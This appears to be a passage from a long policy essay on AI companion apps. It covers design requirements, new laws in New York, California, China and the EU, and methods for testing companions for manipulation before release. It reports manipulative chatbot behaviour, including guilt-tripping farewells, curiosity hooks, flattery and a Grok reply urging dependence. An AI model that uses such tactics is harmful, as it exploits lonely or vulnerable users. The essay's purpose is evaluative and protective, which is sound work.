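| User control of memory | The user can read, correct, delete and export everything saved about him, free of charge. Other uses of it need separate consent | Linky's and Nomi's privacy policies let the companies use data for "any purpose" |
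| Crisis handling | In test conversations written with clinicians, every clear sign of danger gets an immediate offer of human help | Manzini and colleagues cite research in which Replika sometimes said yes when users asked whether to harm themselves |
| Clear pricing | The user sees the price in real money, the limits of each plan and how to cancel before he pays. The character never takes part in the sale | Replika showed the companion's avatar behind its subscription offers |
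| Notice of change | The company announces in advance, in its own name, any change likely to alter the companion, the price or the terms | The terms of four apps allowed changes to take effect immediately and without notice |

A reviewer can check pricing, notification settings and terms in an afternoon. Checking the requirements for what the companion says takes much longer, because a model may answer the same message well nine times and badly the tenth.

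Some conditions are stricter than the proposals they are based on. For example, Manzini and colleagues object to designs that intentionally create dependence, but the condition in the third row applies whether or not the dependence is intended. The reasons are the same as those for disregarding intent in the procedure for recognising dark patterns. The ban on characters taking part in sales extends the earlier rule on cancellations to every purchase, and will cost providers money.

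The last requirement is to tell users about changes in advance, because unexpected changes can hurt them badly. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users responded to a personality update with grief. Advance notice won't prevent grief, but it gives users time to save their chats.

Several of the proposals set a schedule for AI reminders or breaks, or require the companion to keep suggesting human company. The table includes none of these measures, each of which can also hurt the people it is meant to protect.

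### Reminding people that it is an AI

Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single warning is enough when a product encourages long, frequent and intimate conversations. A user who accepted a notice in January may not be thinking of it in June, after a hundred evenings with a character who talks about her day. On an app such as Linky, where real people and AI characters send similar messages, he may not know which is which.

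Reminding users that a companion isn't real probably won't prevent attachment, because many of them already know. Data & Society's *Social Snacks* describes Trevor, who created an AI girlfriend on ChatGPT and jokingly calls her a "diet" girlfriend. He would learn nothing from a pop-up saying that she isn't real. Manzini and colleagues also note that people tend to see human qualities in these systems even when they know they are talking to a machine.

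A reminder that the companion is an AI can also hurt. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in AI companionship, quotes a participant who told the companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that it felt as if there was no one else. No reminder had been sent, so the quotation can't show what reminders do. But it suggests that some people already know they are confiding in an AI and are pained by it, and that an automatic notice in the middle of such a conversation would be unkind.

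A permanent label and an honest answer to anyone who sincerely asks would inform users that the companion is an AI without interrupting their conversations. The companion should say more only when a user seems confused. If a man tells his companion he has booked them a table for two on Friday, it needs to say plainly that it is an AI and can't come. If he says he knows it is software and wants to talk about his father, it should do that without reminding him. Some laws require reminders at fixed intervals, and providers have to comply whether or not they think the reminders help.

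### Memory as care and as lock-in

A companion that forgets the user's sister is in hospital seems careless, and making the user explain it again every night would be cruel. But each saved detail makes the companion harder to leave, because a rival app wouldn't have it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes how platform constraints, privacy practices and corporate control can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. Manzini and colleagues add that a service that becomes more personal over time may lead users to expect loyalty from the company behind it.

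Memory also lets users compare how a companion behaves now with how it behaved before. *From Reliance to Overreliance* quotes a participant who complained to a companion that it no longer sent messages, gifts, flowers and poems. The participant would have had less to miss if the companion had been less affectionate at first.

Letting users take their companion's memories with them is a better way to reduce lock-in than making companions forgetful, which would also remove much of what people value. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends user-controlled memory, data portability, and both technical and emotional support for leaving. A readable export would let someone keep the history or give it to another app, though the new app's model would still respond differently.

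When a user deletes a memory entry, the deletion has to extend to every summary that the software made from it. If a user deletes the entry about his sister, the memory store may still contain a summary from the same week that says he has been worried about a relative in hospital, and a week later the companion may ask how she is. A tester can check for this by saving a distinctive fact, deleting it and then raising the subject several times.

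The provider should also keep memories out of notifications, except for check-ins that the user has asked for.

### Interrupting long conversations

Time limits appeal to people who see companions as something like gambling. The heaviest chatbot users tend to be lonelier, and someone absorbed in a conversation may lose track of time. A prompt to take a break also takes very little work to build. Manzini and colleagues mention pop-ups for adults and firmer limits that parents could set for children, but leave open whether either would be beneficial.

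The best argument against break prompts is that some people have long conversations because they need them. In the experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), companions relieved loneliness, at least for a while. A woman who has finally begun to talk about her divorce may take "You've been chatting for an hour" as a hint that she has said too much. It is also somewhat patronising to tell an adult how to spend her evening, since a long conversation isn't in itself a sign that anything is wrong.

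A gambler's losses grow with each bet, but a second hour of conversation with a companion may do harm, do good or make no difference, so the comparison with gambling doesn't settle the question of time limits. The fairest arrangement for adults is to let them set their own limits outside a chat. If a user asks the app to stop him at midnight, the interface can remind him once, at the next pause, with a button to carry on. The companion character shouldn't deliver the reminder, because he might take it as a sign that she is tired of him. If he is in danger, the app should offer help first and hold the reminder back.

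This arrangement won't help people who never set a limit, and some of them will be the heaviest users. Once a month, the app could show them on a settings screen how many hours they have spent and ask whether they want a limit. A provider that wants to go further should first find out whether interrupted users sleep and feel better, or just tap "continue".

### Suggesting other people without pushing the user away

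Polgar and Ferentinos want companions to encourage human contact occasionally. The reasoning is sound, since a companion can't bring soup or notice that someone has lost weight. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) analysed Reddit users' posts over time and interviewed 15 people. Companion use was associated with more expression of feelings and grief and more attention to other people, but also with more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The study recommends helping people to confide without becoming dependent.

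However, a suggestion to talk to someone else can sound like a refusal to listen. An article on Stuff, a technology site, considers a chatbot that insists on changing the subject after a user says he is depressed. This might be acceptable from a chatbot acting as a tutor, but it would be inappropriate from one acting as a friend or romantic partner, because people expect care from both. A provider that sells friendship and then programs the companion to deflect sadness will therefore hurt the users who believed what it promised. "Have you considered reaching out to friends?" would be especially painful for the participant who was venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else.

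The order of the reply makes a difference. The companion should respond to what the user has said before it mentions anyone else, and then suggest a particular person he has spoken well of, if there is one. Suppose he tells Mara that his new manager humiliated him in a meeting, and he has mentioned getting on with a colleague called Tom. She could reply:

> "That was a rotten thing to do in front of everyone. Tom was there too, wasn't he? He might be good company at lunch tomorrow."

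If he says he would rather not talk to Tom, she should drop the idea and keep listening. If he has nobody, she could mention a film club or a helpline when he seems open to it, but not every time he is sad.

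## What laws now require of companion design

Until late 2025, providers could treat most of that list as advice. Lawmakers have since made several of the items legal requirements, though many of the new rules protect only children.

| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Everyone | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
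| New York's 2025 companion law | 5 November 2025 | Everyone | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties towards known minors | No cap; an injured user can sue for his losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with extra duties towards minors and the elderly | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
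| EU AI Act, duty to disclose | 2 August 2026 | Everyone | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the provider hasn't checked | $25,000 per violation |
| California's SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Under-18s | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

The laws also differ in which products they cover. Five government departments jointly issued China's Measures, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking in a continuing emotional exchange. According to a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction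 Services* (2026), work assistants and question-answering services fall outside the Measures if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, and providers based abroad probably do too.

SB 243 covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which could describe a general assistant. The New York State Senate's S9051B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), is broader. It defines a covered companion as any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer-service bots and research or technical tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other subjects. ChatGPT can talk about almost anything, so the law covers it even when a teenager uses it only for chemistry homework.

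### Telling users that it is an AI

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson, compares the twelve state laws passed by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force on that date, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI.

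In New York, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice for all users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while it continues. The notice can be in writing, so the app can display it without making Mara step out of character.

For adults, SB 243 requires a notice that the companion is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The EU AI Act likewise makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with AI. From 2027, Washington will require providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

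Critics of these notices point out that most users already know they are talking to an AI, and that a reminder can hurt someone who has nobody else to confide in. The Californian and European rules largely avoid this problem, but they leave room to argue about when it is obvious that a companion is an AI. New York's rule is cruder, but an outsider can check compliance much more easily by timing the notices.

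### Letting users leave, and closing a service

China has the clearest rule on letting users end a conversation, and it protects adults as well as children. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must offer a convenient way to exit, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the provider must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. Nearly all the tactics in the farewell audit would break this rule.

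California considered restricting manipulative engagement for all users in SB 243. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a draft that required reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative engagement strategies. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, criticized chatbots that send "I miss you" to make inactive users feel guilty. The bill's final text restricts neither these strategies nor such messages. In the state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, the rules on manipulative engagement techniques, such as points or rewards for continued use, generally protect only minors.

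China also requires a provider that closes a service to warn users in advance or, if it can't, to publish a notice promptly. Users have a separate right to copy and delete their chat history. Latham & Watkins describe no duty to keep a character recognisable or to warn users before replacing the underlying model, so a provider could change a character completely overnight without breaking the notice rule.

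### Simulated emotion, flattery and memory

S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars providers from offering minors twelve features it lists as "unsafe". SB 1119, signed seven weeks earlier, covers many of the same features in narrower terms (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The Californian provisions in the table also protect only children.

| What New York bans from 1 January 2027 | Closest Californian rule from 1 July 2027 |
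|---|---|
| Suggesting that the companion is human, is alive or feels human emotions, even as a fictional character | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | No romantic interest, and no claim to understand the child through a special relationship |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | No requests to spend money to keep the relationship going |
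| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | No encouragement to rely on the companion for emotional support |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory of past conversations off unless a parent turns it on |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Repeated notices that it is an AI |
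| Any further feature the attorney general identifies as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouragement of these, or of harm to others |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | No discouraging a child from seeking help, and no encouragement to hide use |
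| Putting engagement ahead of the companion's safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child must return often |
| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

Under New York's list, a product can hardly be a companion for a minor. Mara could help a fifteen-year-old girl choose a film, but couldn't be her friend, have a favourite director or ask the next day about her sister in hospital. China bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors, and requires a guardian's consent for under-14s to use other companion services. For users of every age, it prohibits excessively catering to their wishes, inducing emotional dependence and damaging their real relationships.

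The main objection to New York's list is its vague wording. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Her organisation gives the example of a chatbot telling a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). This could be encouragement or illegal flattery. Brinsa also reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, worries about the law's effect on tutoring and homework tools and believes it may violate the right to free speech.

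Supporters reply that protecting children shouldn't wait for perfect definitions. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Bores argued that the state could no longer face parents without taking their children's safety seriously. The attorney general can also issue rules that clarify the terms.

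The objection is stronger for some categories than for others. A tester can check for sycophancy by making false statements and counting how often the model agrees, and a claim to feel lonely is easy to recognise. But the ban on personal opinions could cover "I think your second paragraph is better", which helps a pupil and harms nobody. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is also vague, though it lets a tutor praise good work.

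New York's memory rule has a similar problem. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The rule may bar the chatbot from using what she said to warn her. The chatbot could still ask her about allergies again, or warn everyone that the bar contains peanuts, but California's approach is better because its restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

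### Time limits and notifications

New York's three-hour notice only has to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. For users a provider knows are minors, SB 243 adds a reminder to take a break, also every three hours. According to Latham & Watkins, China's Measures require providers to show users of any age who show signs of excessive dependence pop-ups saying that the content is AI-generated, and to send them a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. Someone who chats for 90 minutes four times a day would never reach either interval.

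SB 1119 replaces reminders with limits on children's use. From 1 July 2027, a child can by default spend up to one hour per session and two hours a day with a provider's companions, and push notifications are off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If no parent has a linked account, the settings stay in place until the child turns 18.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. It sets no later date for the deletion, so under California's usual rule the duties end on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start six months later. In between, as the text reads, neither law requires break reminders for children.

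### Crisis response

The laws agree most on crisis response. All twelve state laws require a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help, and this requirement covers adults too. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* makes it unlawful to offer a companion in New York without such a protocol. California requires providers to publish their protocols and, from 1 July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean good detection or a filter that flags harmless messages, such as sad song lyrics.

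Few laws require the protocol to work well, but Oregon's will require providers to draw on clinical best practice in deciding what to do when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a helpline number.

China requires providers to collect an emergency contact or guardian when users register, and to contact that person promptly if they detect a threat to the user's life. This could save someone who would never call a helpline. It could also lead users to hide suicidal thoughts from the app, especially if the emergency contact is someone they fear. SB 1119 accounts for this danger by giving providers two options when they find a credible and imminent threat. They must either notify a linked parent, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

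### Checking users' ages

Most of the state laws apply their rules for minors when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. This gives providers some reason to avoid checking users' ages closely. Colorado and Georgia will require providers to estimate age using commercially reasonable methods, though Georgia will require this only in proportion to the risk of sexual content.

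S9051B reverses the incentive. A provider may offer the twelve features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. A user whose age it hasn't checked therefore gets the version for minors, even if he is an adult. Until the state's detailed rules take effect, the provider may accept a user's own statement that he is under 18, but not that he is an adult.

Adults have good reason to dislike age checks. Companion users confide things they wouldn't tell their doctor, and anyone who obtained those conversations along with a copy of the user's passport could use them for blackmail. The law reduces this risk by requiring providers to offer a choice of methods, at least one of which must avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. The provider must also delete the information after the check, unless another law requires keeping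 it. A user who still refuses the check loses nearly all of the product's companion features.

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticized an earlier draft of the bill, arguing that mandatory age checks contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. The final text still defines a covered minor as someone the provider actually knows is under 18. But it separately requires providers to check users' ages, so the definition matters much less than it appears to.

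California's approach is less burdensome for adults because providers can rely on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, so users don't have to prove their age to every app. A provider that doesn't want to determine ages can give everyone the child protections instead. It can also exclude children and avoid most of SB 1119's duties, which is probably the cheapest option for a small romance app.

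### Risk assessments and audits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion to children in California, a provider will have to assess the risks to them, document what it did to reduce those risks and publish a safety policy. An update is a substantial modification if it "materially changes" the companion's "functionality or performance", as replacing the underlying model often will. By 2028 the provider must also test whether real children and parents can find and use the safety settings.

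Companies must complete a first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for products launched after that date, and then repeat it every two years. They must also complete another audit before releasing a risky modification. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

The exemption partly addresses a complaint from the American Innovators Network, which said the costs would be disproportionate for start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The exemption also covers most companies that sell only companions. Even Character.AI's revenue was far below the threshold. Auditors will therefore start with the largest general assistants, while small companion apps assess their own risks. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed two bills that set standards for AI auditors, DanvilleSanRamon reports.

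China requires providers to complete a safety assessment before launch, after a significant technical change, and when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the reports. App stores must check that the provider has completed the assessment before they list a companion, which probably gives providers a stronger reason to comply than the fines do.

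### A sad goodbye under four sets of rules

Suppose the companion Mara answers a user's goodbye with "I'm sad you're going. Stay a little longer?" The provider offers Mara in all four jurisdictions, and its users include a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old.

**New York.** From January, the reply to the sixteen-year-old falls into at least two banned categories because it claims a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo described this behaviour, in which chatbots simulate sadness when young users leave. The reply to the man is legal if the provider has checked his age, but otherwise the law treats him like the teenager.

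**California.** SB 243 doesn't restrict the reply to either user. From July 2027, California will still allow the reply to the man, but the provider must take "reasonable measures" to stop Mara from telling a child that she has emotions or discouraging the child from taking a break. A provider that trained Mara not to do this and tested for it has a defence if she still sends one such reply. New York's definition covers features that produce a banned output "at any point" in an interaction, and it is unclear whether a single banned output breaks the law.

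**China.** Both users have asked to leave, and Mara's question continues the interaction, so the reply probably breaks the exit rule. If Mara said only "I'm sad you're going," the case would be harder to judge, because a regulator would have to decide whether the remark induces dependence. If Mara is the teenager's virtual girlfriend, the provider was already breaking the law before the goodbye.

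The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation protects both users, but its conditions are strict. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. This must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. In the farewell experiment, a needy reply kept people for less than half a minute, too short a delay to count as significant harm. A companion that kept a suicidal user awake night after night might qualify, but the provider could still argue that behaviour the model learned in training isn't "purposefully" manipulative. A separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their age, could help the teenager, but it also requires significant harm.

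The possible penalties vary widely by jurisdiction. Suppose Mara sends the reply a total of 1,000 times to 200 teenagers. If a New York court counted each reply as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, and the attorney general could also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. If a California court treated the faulty design as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million if the violation was negligent and $3 million if it was intentional. In China, the fine would be at most 200,000 yuan, but regulators could also stop new registrations or order the provider to end the service.

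The curiosity hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", held people longest in the experiment. It contains no flattery, claim of emotion or implied relationship, so it fits none of New York's categories well, even for children, unless the attorney general adds one. California's rule on discouraging breaks might cover it for minors, and China's exit rule covers it for everyone. A provider that only worked through New York's list could therefore keep this hook while removing clumsier farewells.

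### Enforcement so far

Regulators have mostly used older, more general laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025 for processing personal data without a valid legal basis and failing to explain its practices adequately or check users' ages. In the United States, the Young People's Alliance and two other advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission in January 2025 that Replika used deceptive marketing and encouraged emotional dependence. That September the commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and make money from them. It didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

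In the largest case, filed in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy. Such laws need no list of forbidden phrases and can protect adults as well as teenagers. A company that complies with the companion statutes may still violate consumer protection laws, because both SB 243 and SB 1119 provide that their duties add to those in other laws.

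## How to test a companion for manipulation before release

A model's replies vary, so a few conversations can't show whether a companion breaks a rule against guilt trips. A provider has to run a large number of conversations, count the bad replies and decide beforehand how many are too many. The work goes in this order:

1. Write scenarios in which companions are likely to manipulate.
2. Have a language model play the user through whole conversations and return visits.
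3. Score every reply against a written rule.
4. Check the scores against people's judgement.
5. Compare the failure rate with a limit that the team fixed in advance.
6. Keep measuring after launch.

### Writing the scenarios

For each test scenario, the team defines who the user is, what he wants and what counts as a failure. For example, a man who has chatted with Mara for forty minutes says he has an early shift. Mara fails if her reply breaks any of the rules for a good goodbye. The team also needs to test ordinary conversations in which nobody is leaving or upset, because a companion can pass every manipulation test by being cold.

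Public benchmarks, which are fixed tests that anyone can run, provide ready-made material. *DarkBench* (2025) describes six dark patterns and tests 14 models for them with 660 prompts, some written by hand to provoke each pattern and the rest written by language models in the same style. Many of the prompts concern general assistants, for instance whether a model favours particular brands, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest to companion providers.

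*INTIMA* comes closer to testing what companions do. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built it from 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship. They listed what the users did, such as naming the AI, grieving with it or preferring it to people, and had three language models write prompts for 31 of these behaviours. Another model then rated each reply to these prompts on eight traits. Four reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, humanlike claims, keeping the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for example by directing the user to human help.

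On the *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*, higher scores indicate more companionship-reinforcing replies. Google's Gemma-3 scores 95.2, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 80.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4 59.5, though these are all fairly old models. The key finding in Kaffee and colleagues' 2026 conference slides is that boundaries weaken just as users become more vulnerable. The leaderboard supports this for Claude Sonnet, which scores 72.0 on prompts about relationships and 91.7 on prompts about personal struggles, but not for Phi-4 and o3-mini, which get their lowest scores on personal struggles.

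A companion provider can't simply aim for a low INTIMA score, because the benchmark counts some of a companion's intended behavior as a fault. For example, a companion that happily accepts a name scores worse than one that refuses. Kaffee and colleagues also note that users found GPT-5-mini "colder" after its boundaries improved. The ratings for whether a companion keeps users talking or isolates them are more useful, since no companion needs to do either.

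### Simulating users over many turns and visits

DarkBench and INTIMA send one message and grade one reply, so they can't detect a companion that declines to call itself the user's girlfriend on Monday and gives in on Thursday. Newer benchmarks have a language model play the user, which lets the conversation develop.

ImpactBench, the large benchmark that found models better at being helpful than at avoiding harm, runs conversations of up to six turns. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give the simulated user a background, a goal and a few "anchors", moves to make at set points, such as repeating a request after a refusal. Between anchors, the simulated user responds freely. In a small check, repeated runs of the same scenario covered different planned moves 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% without. Anchors therefore make it easier to compare two versions of a companion fairly.

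The ten models did poorly on emotional dependence. On average, they avoided the harmful behaviours in 35% of conversations, and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, did so in about 60%. The models avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only one of 60 conversations (1.7%). That figure may be so low partly because the rule is too broad and counts harmless offers of further help as failures. A provider that uses the test should read some of the failed conversations before trusting the number.

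*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) puts more pressure on the model. Its simulated users include Ray, a widowed engineer who starts with small talk, and Priya, a lawyer who has fallen out with a friend. Over as many as 12 turns, the user increasingly treats the chatbot as human, grows attached to it, hands it decisions, or does all three. In a control condition the same user does none of these, which shows how much of the model's behaviour is a response to the pressure. One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7".

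| Benchmark | Material | Longest conversation | Who grades | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DarkBench* | 660 prompts | One reply | Language models; experts reviewed samples | Dark patterns in about half of conversations, according to *AI Watchdog* |
| INTIMA | 368 prompts | One reply | One language model | Companionship-reinforcing replies outnumber boundary-maintaining ones |
| ImpactBench | 4,854 scenarios per model, on many subjects | Six turns | One language model; experts reviewed samples | Models avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of tests |
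| CoMPASS | Four users in five conditions, 800 conversations in all | Twelve turns | Two language models | Averages from 0.14 (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.99 (an older Grok) on a scale from 0 to 3 |

CoMPASS also imitates return visits by having a simulated user who can open a message as though days had passed. But the model still receives the whole conversation, whereas a real companion would have to rely on its memory store. To test a real return visit, the team should close the session, let the software save its memories, move the clock forward and start a new session. The team should run this test in the finished app, with the system prompt, memory store and filters in place.

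### Scoring the replies

Reading thousands of conversations takes people weeks, so most teams use a language model as the judge. Judges do best with narrow questions. "After the user said goodbye, did the reply include a question?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How manipulative was this, from 0 to 3?"

The judge should see the whole conversation and mark every reply, because a companion whose first answer would pass can fail later. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user complained that her sister gave unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first explained that an AI doesn't understand people as a human does, but when she pressed it, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

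CoMPASS shows how much results can depend on the choice of judge. Across all 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, and the judges put the eight models in almost the same order. But the main judge gave the best score, 0, to 52.4% of replies, while the other gave it to only 8.9%. The worst model's average score was 7.1 times the best model's according to one judge and 2.4 times according to the other. In seven of Singh and colleagues' 24 comparisons between a model under one type of pressure and the same model in the control condition, the judges disagreed about whether pressure made the model's behaviour worse or better.

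A provider can choose between underlying models using only a ranking, but a release limit depends on the measured rate of manipulation. Changing the judge can change that rate even if the companion stays the same, so the provider should use the same judge, with the same wording, for the old and new versions.

Using several judges can help reduce random mistakes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of how people confide in AI, graded replies on INTIMA's traits by majority vote of three judges, and all three disagreed in only about 1.57% of cases. But judges can still miss the same problems, especially if they come from the same company. In CoMPASS, one model both played the users and served as the main judge.

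The team should also score how well the companion supports its users. *CompanionBench* (2026), a Chinese and English benchmark, tries to distinguish real support from merely sounding warm, and finds that leading models fail mostly at providing real support.

### Checking the scorer against people

CoMPASS had no human raters, so nobody knows which of its judges was more accurate. ImpactBench had 19 outside experts review a sample of conversations. On the four criteria that several experts rated, its judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. Pairs of experts agreed in only 44% to 73% of cases, depending on the criterion. If trained people can't agree on whether a reply breaks a rule, the team should rewrite the rule before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

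Two reviewers could separately label a few hundred of a companion's replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed, because any manipulation it missed will be among them. The reviewers also need training, since untrained people overlook a good deal of manipulation.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 adults under 30 eleven pairs of chatbot replies and asked whether either reply felt manipulative. One reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. Thirty-one participants noticed a sexualised role-play with a child, but only 19 noticed padding that drew out the conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. When a chatbot praised someone for stopping their medication, one participant called the reply "heart-warming". Companions use subtle patterns like padding and flattery all the time, so a test that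 relies on a panel of ordinary users might miss half the flattery.

The study's overall recognition rate of 82.9% doesn't match its average of about 7.5 patterns recognised out of 11, which would be 68%. The higher figure may include people who recognised a pattern only after the interviewer had defined it. The rates for individual patterns are safer to use.

### Whether noticing manipulation protects people

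When participants in Shi and colleagues' study recognised a reply as manipulative, they usually rejected it, but in 18.4% of cases they still preferred it. Some found it comforting or convenient. Participants compared two replies side by side, which is much easier than resisting a manipulative one in the middle of a conversation.

*AI Watchdog* tested 150 adults in live conversations with a chatbot that helped them plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages followed instructions to use a dark pattern, and participants made a choice after each of the ten. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative. Some had no help, some read about dark patterns beforehand, and others saw an animated dog bark beside the chat whenever software detected one. Half of those who read about dark patterns also had to write an example of a manipulative message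 before the chat, and half of those who saw the dog had to write an answer to each warning.

Four in five participants flagged none of the ten messages, and no form of help clearly changed that. But live warnings that people could dismiss cut the share of manipulative suggestions they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. For example, half of the people without help chose a hotel that was worse and more expensive than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. People who had to answer each warning followed 63% of the suggestions, which wasn't clearly different from the share with no help or with dismissible warnings.

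Noticing manipulation therefore doesn't reliably protect people, and a timely warning can help them even if they never report noticing anything. People flagged claims to human feelings and experiences most often, at 14%, yet they followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with those claims. These are averages, so they don't show whether the people who flagged a message also followed it. Each group had only 30 people, and their choices had no real consequences. The participants also weren't fond of the chatbot, and affection for a companion could make a warning about it easier to ignore or more upsetting to read.

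Given these results, a provider should remove manipulative behaviour from a companion before release rather than keep it and add a barking dog to warn users, since users can't be expected to catch it themselves.

### Setting a release threshold

Suppose Mara answers 200 test goodbyes without a single manipulative reply. If her true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^200, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. The team can therefore say only that her true rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The farewell audit also sent each app 200 goodbyes, so even Flourish's perfect score is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

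Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the highest rate consistent with those trials at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the team needs about 600 clean trials. The exact number is 598, the smallest n for which 0.995^n is no more than 0.05.

If a companion replies manipulatively to 0.5% of goodbyes, a user who says goodnight every evening would get about two manipulative replies a year, and a provider handling 100,000 goodbyes a day would send 500 daily. That rate might be tolerable for "Leaving already?" but not for a reply that ignores a suicidal message, so each type of failure needs its own limit. Each persona also needs its own limit, because a good average can hide one persona that constantly begs users to stay.

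Requiring 600 trials without a failure would also reject many good companions. One with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 45% chance of failing at least once. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer. With 2,000 trials and a limit of four failures, a companion with a 0.5% failure rate passes only about 3% of the time, while one with a 0.1% rate passes about 95% of the time.

The team has to set these numbers before testing starts. If it runs a 600-trial test five times on a companion whose true rate is 0.5%, the chance of at least one pass is 23%. After a failure, the team should fix the cause and test again with new scenarios.

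Comparing two versions takes more trials than testing one. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, with an 80% chance of catching it if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation is:

n per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.01)²

This gives about 765 trials of each version, and a slightly more careful formula gives 768, so the team should plan for about 770. A test with 200 trials of each version would miss most such increases.

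All these figures rest on assumptions that are easy to break:

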